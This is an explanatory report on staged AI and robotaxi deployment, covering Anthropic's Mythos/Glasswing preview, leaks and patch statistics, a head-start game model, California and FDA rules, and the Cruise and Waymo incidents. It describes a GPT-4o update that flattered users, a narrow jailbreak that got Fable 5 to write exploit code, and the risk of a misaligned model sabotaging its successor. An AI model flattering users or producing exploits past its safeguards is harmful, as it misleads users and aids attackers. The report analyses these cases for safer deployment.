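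*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, explains what went wrong. Results had looked good in the automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed their doubts. It trusted the users' ratings and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

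A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. People often enjoy flattery, so another million ratings could have made OpenAI more confident in a bad update. The training had also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal of quality, so both the training and the test favoured answers that people liked in the moment.

A direct test for flattery would have caught the problem. For example, testers could show the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. If the old model gave the user a kinder verdict in 10% of pairs and the new one did so in 30%, a hundred pairs for each model would be enough to show the difference. Someone would also have needed the authority to stop the launch over the result. OpenAI has since said it will treat such problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence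 is testers' judgement rather than a number.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview as a limited preview, mainly to give defenders a head start. It considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that selected organisations would use the model to repair their own software and open-source code. It had no plans to make this version generally available.

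Reports of the number of organisations differ because they count different groups at different times.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, for a total of about 200 |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, a version with strong safeguards. Existing partners get Mythos 5, with fewer |
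| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both models after a US government order |
| 26 June–1 July | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5, then the public regains Fable 5 |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access |

The partners that joined in June included power, water and healthcare organisations, which the first group had largely lacked. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

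Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relayed a Bloomberg report that members of a private Discord chat had been using the model since the day it was announced, despite the restriction on access. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online location from what it knew of the company's habits. The Next Web reported that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to Bloomberg, the group had not used the model for attacks, but it still had access two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems, which suggests that its own monitoring had not already dealt with the problem.

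### The public version and its safeguards

Fable 5 came out nine weeks after the first announcement. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but sends risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards robust enough for such a release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

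Project Glasswing couldn't provide much evidence about those safeguards because its partners were given access to do the kind of work that the safeguards block, so Anthropic needed another way to learn how they might fail. In April it planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. Later, government bodies, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

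Within three days of the release, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had used a narrower trick to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut out everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could also write the same exploit. If so, the technique gave attackers little they didn't already have. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

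The episode shows the limits of testing safeguards before a release, since new testers soon found something that had not turned up in thousands of hours of work. It also shows that a developer should decide beforehand how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring bypasses on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to discover.

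Anthropic still divides access this way. The page for *Claude Fable 5.2* says that many questions about security and biology go to weaker models, while security teams can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

### How many flaws were fixed

According to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody repairs it, and there is much less evidence about repairs.

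The clearest success before Fable 5's release was in Firefox. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Other repaired flaws included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

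Progress in other open-source software was much slower. The counts below include flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

| Date of count in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Early September | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |
| 2 November | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

The first row comes from the Cloud Security Alliance. The others combine the fixed and unfixed entries that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted in Anthropic's public ledger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) also reports that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes in September, about twice as many as its ledger. The number of fixes is therefore uncertain, but even the higher figure leaves most of the reported flaws without a known fix.

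*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) compares the 217 fixes in November with the 37,966 flaws that Anthropic said the project had found. The comparison makes the record look worse than it is. Anthropic (2026) calls these flaws "candidates" and counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, so many won't be real. The ledger also doesn't measure what companies repaired in their own products, and Mozilla alone reported more fixes than the ledger contains.

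Nobody outside the companies knows how many of those private repairs there were. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that a survey of some partners counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. "Verified" means only that a flaw is real, so the count may include flaws that nobody has fixed.

Open-source repairs are slow partly because volunteers do much of the work. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and had checked 34 by early November. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. Companies repairing their own code don't have to wait for volunteers. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

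The unrepaired flaws may be less dangerous than they appear from the headline figures. Among the flaws in the September ledger rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity found that attackers had exploited two of 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. This doesn't establish that the head start worked, because attackers may never have wanted to exploit most of these flaws.

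### A model of the head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker to study how long defenders should have such a model to themselves. The laboratory moves first by choosing a window of W weeks in which only the defender has the new model. A window of zero is an immediate public release. The laboratory can also keep the model from both sides, which the paper calls an embargo.

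The other two players, a defender and an attacker, then race to patch or exploit the same software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Once a patch is out, the attacker can instead find the flaw by studying the patch. Each week the attacker uses a working exploit, it does damage in proportion to the share of users who haven't installed the patch.

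The laboratory chooses the window that maximises

U(W) = u(W) − c × W

Here u(W) is the defender's welfare, which falls as damage increases, and c is the cost to the laboratory of each week's delay.

Each step has a fixed chance κ of success per week, so it takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Mythos, the estimated chance is 31% for finding a flaw and 26% for writing an exploit, so an attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. A defender with Mythos needs about 10.2 weeks, including one to ship the patch. Repeating this calculation for different arrangements shows why the gap between the two sides matters more than how capable the model is.

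| Who has Mythos (the others have Opus 4.6) | Weeks until the patch ships | Weeks until the exploit works | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 13.2 | 11.7 | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both sides | 10.2 | 7.1 | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 10.2 | 11.7 | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

A public release speeds up both the attacker and the defender but helps the attacker more, while a preview speeds up only the defender. These averages are for a single flaw and leave out the study of shipped patches, which the full game includes.

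Which side finishes first depends on the model. By the paper's estimates, the defender would finish about four and a half weeks ahead if both sides used GPT-4o, an older and much weaker model. Mythos favours attackers partly because its largest improvement over Opus 4.6 was in writing exploits, where the estimated weekly chance of success rose from 14% to 26%.

For Mythos, the best preview window with two flaws was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 per week under a public release to 0.27. With only one flaw, the best window was 12 weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5 after nine weeks, but its safeguards kept attackers from getting everything the partners had. The model behind these estimates cannot represent a release with safeguards.

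The 24 weeks is an estimate based on uncertain inputs. Landolt and colleagues got the chances of success by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate them from test results. They had no data on what delay costs a laboratory, so they tried a range of values and picked one for the main result. The finding that some preview is better than none is more reliable than the 24-week figure. When they varied the chances of success within the range of the simulated experts' disagreement, a preview of some length was the best choice in 95% of runs for Mythos and at least 80% for earlier models.

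### Leaks, rival models and slow patching

The game assumes that no attacker gets the new model until the window closes. The Discord group showed that outsiders can get it sooner, though access by one group that launched no attacks is very different from a public release. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China must already have breached the model too, but he was guessing from how easily the group had got in.

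A preview can be worthwhile even if it might leak. In the game, a 24-week window improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 units, while the laboratory loses 1.2 from the delay. If a leak on the first day would wipe out the whole benefit, the expected benefit would still exceed the loss from delay as long as the chance of such a leak was below about 65%. That threshold depends on the assumed loss from delay, and a laboratory that expected a leak would do better with a shorter window.

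Rival models are a more serious problem, because the game has only one laboratory and the attacker can't go elsewhere. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. Some critics thought attackers already had much of what they needed. A briefing by flyingpenguin (2026) described how a researcher named Provos used older Claude models and GLM 5.1, whose weights anyone can download, to reproduce a Mythos finding and discover new flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called it simply untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

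These objections are stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, which require much more than finding a flaw. But defenders would lose most of their head start even if rivals caught up only at finding flaws. In the calculation above, attackers who found flaws as easily as Mythos but still wrote exploits at the old rate would need 10.4 weeks, which would cut the defender's lead from a week and a half to a day or two.

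Slow patching causes similar trouble. The game assumes that Mythos helps the defender write and test patches as well as find flaws. Landolt and colleagues found that these two rates had the most influence on the result. If volunteers repair software no faster than before, the defender needs 11.8 weeks and finishes slightly behind an attacker with the older model. Something similar happened in open-source software, where reports more than doubled between September and November but the ledger gained only 15 fixes.

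A longer window would help only if defenders could use the time. For open-source projects, money for maintainers and tested patches would probably do more good than another month of scanning. At the launch, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups, compared with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It later said it would shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them.

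A developer planning a preview should track how many reported flaws have patches and how many users have installed those patches. Anthropic's count of flaws found grew quickly throughout the project, but that count doesn't measure how many were fixed.

### Who gets early access

A restricted preview gives another advantage to organisations that already have large security teams. Apple and Google could use Mythos Preview in April, while a small hospital's software supplier probably could not. The supplier still benefits when Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes software the supplier uses, but nobody may be checking its own code. In June, when about 200 organisations had access, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need it.

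Anthropic argues for starting with a small group because a few organisations maintain software that billions of people use, so fixing that software protects many people who never have access to the model. Wider access also makes leaks more likely. Lindner pointed out that thousands of people probably had access through the original partners alone. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200.

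Independent researchers complain that they can't check the developer's claims. Schneier objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. The company replies that publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. The software industry usually discloses a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

Anthropic's ledger is a partial answer. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a short string of characters computed from the full description. When it later releases the description, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that Anthropic wrote that text before publishing the hash. The hash can't show whether the flaw mattered or whether a cheaper model would have found it. To judge that, outsiders need to use the model themselves, or at least see what it missed and how many false reports it produced.

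Some outside testers got access, including the UK AI Security Institute and the security company XBOW. Their results are valuable, but Anthropic decided who could take part. A developer could let an independent body select some of the researchers, and let those researchers publish unfavourable results once the affected software is safe.

Governments also affect who gets access to limited previews. The US order in June excluded foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and international partners had to wait longer than the first US organisations to get Mythos 5 back. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Defenders outside the United States therefore can't rely on a developer's promise of access.

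Since October, Anthropic has let security teams apply for a level of access that suits their work. In one test of 50 hacking tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50, and those for the basic defensive level blocked 46. The safeguards for the next level, which is for teams with permission to attack systems as a test, blocked none. A small company can now apply without being a Glasswing partner, but approval for defensive work alone may not let it try realistic attacks on its own network.

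## Deciding when to widen access

Before each wider stage, somebody has to decide whether the evidence from the last one is good enough. If they set the criteria only after the results are in and customers are waiting, they will be tempted to accept whatever the results are. In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it identifies or measures any particular risk.

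### Writing the rule before the results

Suppose a hospital group is testing software for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Three hospitals use it, a radiologist still reads every image, and the group hopes to extend it to twenty hospitals.

The group should first list in writing the failures the trial is meant to find, such as missed collapsed lungs and slow responses to the software's alerts. The list makes it harder to cite the trial later as evidence about something it couldn't test, like whether radiologists lose skill over several years.

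Next, the group decides how much exposure it needs. If it won't accept software that misses more than one collapsed lung in 20, the rule of three requires the software to catch 60 in a row. At one collapsed lung per 200 X-rays, that takes about 12,000 X-rays.

A rule that allows no misses will reject a lot of good software. A program that misses only one collapsed lung in 100 has just a 55% chance of getting through 60 cases without a miss. After a single miss, the group could extend the trial to 95 cases in total and pass the software if there are no more misses. This raises the good program's chance of passing to 78%. The chance of passing a program that misses one in 20 also rises, but only from 5% to 7%. That seems a fair trade, as long as the group agrees to it before the trial starts. A group that waits until the first miss to add a second chance may well add another after the next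 miss. Under this rule two misses should end the trial, because the software can no longer pass.

The group also has to check that the 60 cases resemble those at the other hospitals. If only six of them came from portable X-ray machines, the software could catch all six and still miss about 40% of collapsed lungs on portable images in general. In that case, the group could extend the software to fixed machines and continue the trial for portable ones.

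Finally, the hospital should confirm that it can return to its old arrangement. Staff can switch the software off in a minute, but if the hospital has already cut its night radiologists, nobody will be there to read the X-rays. It should keep the old arrangement in place until the wider stage has passed its own test.

### What a developer can take back

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. A robotaxi company can take its cars off the road, and a regulator can order it to. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's 2026 deployment rules, lets the department reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or require a test driver or other staff in the car. If the cars pose an imminent hazard, the restriction can take effect immediately, as Waymo's freeway ban did. The department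 lifts the restriction once it is satisfied from the company's data that the problem is fixed. These partial measures are useful because a regulator that could only suspend the whole permit might hesitate to act on a moderate problem.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. The developer's classifiers and monitoring don't come with the downloaded file, and users can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A good record as a hosted service is therefore weak evidence that the weights are safe to publish. The developer needs to test the model without those safeguards, including copies it has deliberately trained to be harmful, as OpenAI did in 2025 before publishing the weights of gpt-oss.

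Publishing weights lets anyone study the model, and no company or government can then take it away from people who depend on it. But the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards, so the decision needs stronger evidence than opening a hosted service to the same number of people.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model only while no one else has a copy. If someone steals the weights, switching off the servers won't withdraw the model.

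### When an update resets the count

Some evidence from earlier use can still count after an update. If a new release changes how a robotaxi predicts other drivers' movements, the miles driven before it are still good evidence about the brakes and sensors, but much weaker evidence about how the car behaves at junctions. The developer should list what the release changed and restart the count for every class of failure that the change could affect. For a newly trained language model, that may be nearly every class.

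Engineers won't always realise what a change could affect. The release that caused Waymo's school bus fault changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and someone could easily have approved it without thinking about buses.

A company can limit the damage by giving each release to a small part of its fleet first. Waymo's cars drive about 550,000 miles a day, so 5% of them would cover roughly 190,000 miles in a week. If needless hard stops normally happen once every 10,000 miles, the company would expect about 19, and a release that doubled the rate would stand out. Serious crashes are too rare for a week of driving to reveal an increase. Even if the release made airbag crashes ten times as common as in Waymo's record, the test group would probably go the week without one.

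The number of past releases also matters. A company that has shipped 26 updates without introducing a serious fault can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one update in nine will introduce one. Driving the same 26 versions for another hundred million miles would not lower that one-in-nine limit.

US medical device law lets a maker get approval for some updates before it has made them. Normally, the maker must return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. The maker can then release those updates without a new application if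 it follows the plan.

For example, a company that sells eye-screening software might plan to support a second camera, and commit to detecting at least 87% of disease in 1,000 images from that camera. If the updated software detects 84%, the company can't release it under the plan. The company has to set the pass mark before it knows the result. But a plan can include only changes that the company foresaw and that keep the device within its intended use.

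California's rules for deployed vehicles depend on how a change affects the permit. California DMV lists seven changes that need an amended permit:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles an hour higher
- a new area
- the removal of a restricted condition, such as heavy rain
- a new vehicle model
- different days or hours

For most light vehicles, the company must then drive at least 25,000 test miles and submit an updated safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. New driving software does not by itself require an amendment. A company needs an amendment to run its cars an hour later at night, but not to replace the software that controls when they brake, unless the replacement changes something listed in the permit.

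| | Device with a change control plan | Deployed robotaxi in California | Hosted frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve an ordinary update | The FDA, in advance, through the plan | Nobody outside the company | Usually nobody outside the company |
| What triggers a new review | A significant change outside the plan | One of the seven listed changes | Mostly the developer's own policy |
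| Who sets the pass mark | The maker, with the FDA's agreement | The company | The developer |

The FDA's approach would suit robotaxis quite well. A company could agree with the DMV that each release must handle every past incident correctly in simulation, and then run in a small part of the fleet for a set number of miles. The approach would suit frontier models less well, because developers often don't know what a new general-purpose model will be able to do, whereas the maker of a scan reader can describe how it will retrain it.

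### What 50,000 miles can show

California requires at least 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and at least another 50,000 without one. Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles at each stage and heavy trucks need 500,000, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The firm adds that California will be the only state to set a specific mileage.

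Driving 50,000 miles without a failure puts the failure rate below about one in 17,000 miles. This helps rule out frequent faults but reveals little about crashes. Human drivers are in about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, so even a much worse driver would often drive 50,000 miles without one.

| Crash rate compared with the human average | Chance of 50,000 miles without a police-reported crash |
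|---|---|
| The same | 85% |
| Twice as high | 72% |
| 5 times as high | 44% |
| 10 times as high | 19% |
| 18 times as high | 5% |

A clean record over 50,000 miles rules out only a crash rate more than about 18 times the human average, and a death rate more than about 5,000 times the human average. The two stages total 100,000 miles, but a safety driver may have prevented crashes in the first 50,000. The 25,000 miles for an amended permit could rule out only a crash rate more than 36 times the human average.

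The California DMV asks for 50,000 test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain", but they don't have to be free of incidents. It also asks for reports of collisions, hard braking and, for driverless systems, immobilised cars. It must then be satisfied that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk" and leave the department to decide how much testing is enough.

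A minimum mileage is reasonable if people don't mistake it for proof. It gives the department some data to examine, but most of the argument has to come from the safety case. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour could drive the full distance in 20 hours. A better minimum would also count encounters, such as 200 with emergency vehicles and 200 with roadworks, because a company can't collect those by driving round the same quiet streets.

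### Cruise and candid reporting

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had already driven millions of miles without a driver when it lost its driverless permits in October 2023, so a mileage requirement would not have stopped it.

On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The California DMV said that Cruise first showed it a video that ended before the dragging, while Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were dangerous and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

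Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show regulators the full video but that poor internet connections had hampered some of the meetings. Staff who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the next month.

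Cruise recalled 950 cars to update the software that made the car pull over, but restoring the DMV's confidence was harder. A permit depends on the company's honesty as well as its engineering, because most of what a regulator knows about a fleet comes from the company that runs it. If one report leaves out the worst part of a crash, the regulator has to wonder about all the others.

Under the 2026 rules, companies must sign the plans and reports in their applications under penalty of perjury. The California DMV may suspend a permit immediately if a company has misrepresented safety information. It may also suspend a permit after 30 days' notice if a company's submissions are incorrect or misleading.

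A regulator can test a company's reporting before any scandal. It can collect incidents from independent sources, such as emergency calls and school bus cameras, and check how many the company reported. If the company's log contains 24 of the 30 incidents it was required to report, the log probably misses about a fifth of similar ones. The regulator should then trust the company's figures less, and perhaps postpone the next permit until the reporting improves.

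### The cost of waiting

Holding back a system that is safer than people also leads to avoidable deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled this for automated cars in *The Enemy of Good* (RAND, 2017). They compared allowing sales once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They ran the comparison for many possible futures, varying how quickly the cars improved and were adopted. Early release saved more lives over the long term in every case, and in some futures it saved hundreds of thousands more over 30 years.

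The totals are so large because a delay at the start can push back everything that follows. If automated cars eventually did half of US driving and halved the death rate on those miles, they would save about 10,000 lives a year. Reaching that point a year later would mean about 10,000 more deaths.

The argument depends on knowing that the cars are 10% safer. A test would need about 51 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a 10% reduction in deaths, according to the formula in Kalra's earlier work with Paddock. At Waymo's recent pace, that would take about 250 years. Injury data would give an answer much sooner, but a regulator would still be acting on an estimate.

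This uncertainty matters more when the expected improvement is small. Suppose a fleet will drive a billion miles next year, over which human drivers would cause about 12 deaths. If the cars are 10% safer than human drivers, releasing them saves about one life. If they are 50% more dangerous, releasing them causes about six more deaths. With only these two possibilities, release saves lives on average only if the chance that the cars are more dangerous is below about one in six. If the expected improvement is 80%, release saves lives on average even when that chance is as high as 60%. The case against waiting is therefore strong for a system with Waymo's record of avoiding injuries, but weak for one that its maker believes is slightly safer than human drivers.

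Critics of early release argue that a scandal could delay the technology for everyone, which is possible, but only a long delay would outweigh the benefit of starting earlier. If releasing a year early carries a 20% chance of a scandal, the scandal would have to set the technology back by more than five years to outweigh the gain. Cruise's failure ended one of the leading US robotaxi services, but Waymo kept its permits and has driven more than 250 million driverless miles since. A scandal at the only company in a field, or one that led to a national ban, could do much more harm.

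A developer can avoid some of the delay by preparing for the next stage while the current one is running. If it waits until a pilot ends to train staff or write its withdrawal plan, it adds months without learning anything more about the system.

### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described several delays that the company had imposed on itself. News reports sometimes confused them. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of training a model, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), but *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a delay to a public release.

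| Measure | When it ends |
|---|---|
| Delayed pretraining of the next model | In January 2027, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress |
| Paused general release of new frontier models | When the classifiers that block misuse have improved |
| Limited staff use of one frontier model | After further testing and stronger monitoring |
| No use of a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones | 14 days after training |

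The pretraining delay is meant mainly to give Anthropic time to protect its model weights from theft and improve the next model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. There is some evidence that Anthropic is using the time. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems and built computing clusters with tightly limited access. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. However, the number of fixes doesn't establish how much harder theft has become, because one serious weakness can matter more than thousands of small ones.

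The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers that figure slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments may be right, since a delay can reduce a company's commercial lead without slowing progress towards dangerous models much.

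Pausing general release protects the public from misuse of the new models and from any other problem that grows with the number of users. The pause ends when a specific safeguard improves, which is better than ending on a set date. But it doesn't protect anyone from what a model does inside the laboratory, where the hacking incidents of 2026 began. The limits on staff use address that danger more directly.

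The 14-day wait could protect against a misaligned model that sabotages its successor or passes on its own faults. Testers have a fair chance of finding common, recognisable behaviour in two weeks. They could easily miss something subtler, since Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest of the hacking incidents it reported in July. The wait applies only to research meant to improve capabilities, so staff may still use the model for other work.

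The wait slows progress more than the pretraining delay does. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait in place throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The second delay is longer than 14 days because the wait applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. All these figures depend on one forecasting model, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

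Amodei has proposed that the law require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months. He welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait, and thinks the 14-day version is also worthwhile as practice. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks development should stop altogether.

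Their disagreement is mostly about how much time safety research needs, which no trial of a waiting period can settle. Anthropic could make its experiment more informative by publishing the tests it will run during the 14 days and the results that would lead it to extend the wait. Outsiders could then judge whether 14 days was long enough for those tests, and whether Anthropic extended the wait when a model failed one.

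## What appears only after wide deployment

Some failures appear only with more copies of the system, more users, more years or more attackers than a test can supply, however long the developer delays release. The developer learns about these failures from the public, and how soon it does depends on the records people keep.

### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and wait for a reply. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to arrive much faster than usual, the assistants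 fell behind, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

In those 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of them the car drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to fetch it. The total includes some stops that weren't caused by dark traffic lights, such as those in ordinary traffic jams.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. Most reports came in after Waymo had suspended the service, probably because cancelling rides doesn't move a car that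 is already stuck.

A small fleet would probably not have shown this fault. In normal service, cars need help at unrelated moments, so a company can staff for the average number of requests plus a margin, and the larger the fleet, the smaller that margin is relative to the average. Suppose a small fleet has four requests open at a time on average. That number typically varies by about its square root, which is two, so ten assistants would cover nearly every busy moment. A fleet 25 times as large has 100 requests open on average, varying by about ten, so 130 assistants are enough. If a power cut then triples the requests in both fleets, the small company is two assistants short and the large one is 170 short. If it only doubles them, the small company still has enough assistants, but the large one is 70 short.

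These staffing numbers are invented, but Waymo's explanation fits them. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The checks suited a small fleet but caused the trouble once the fleet was large.

In a large fleet, stalled cars can also trap each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free them in a particular order.

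An incident on 8 June 2025 had been a warning, though it was small enough to dismiss easily as a one-off. According to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls to the same hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

Waymo could have found the weakness without a real power cut by estimating how many requests its fleet would make if every traffic light went dark and comparing that with how many its assistants could answer. It has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell the cars that a whole area has lost power, so that they ask for help less often. Those changes deal with power cuts, but an earthquake might also damage the phone network that the cars use to reach the assistants. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises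 Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake. San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and rehearse them with the city. That seems a sensible minimum, since a tabletop rehearsal costs very little.

### Rare users and long conversations

Some failures depend on who is using the system. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of severe distress or unusual attachment to the chatbot. The table applies these estimates to a preview with 1,000 users and to the 800 million weekly users given in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

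| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Expected among 1,000 | Expected among 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.7 | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.5 | 1.2 million |

In a given week, a preview with 1,000 typical users would have about a 50% chance of including nobody with signs of psychosis or mania, and about a 22% chance of including nobody with signs of suicidal planning. A preview for programmers or company staff might include fewer such people.

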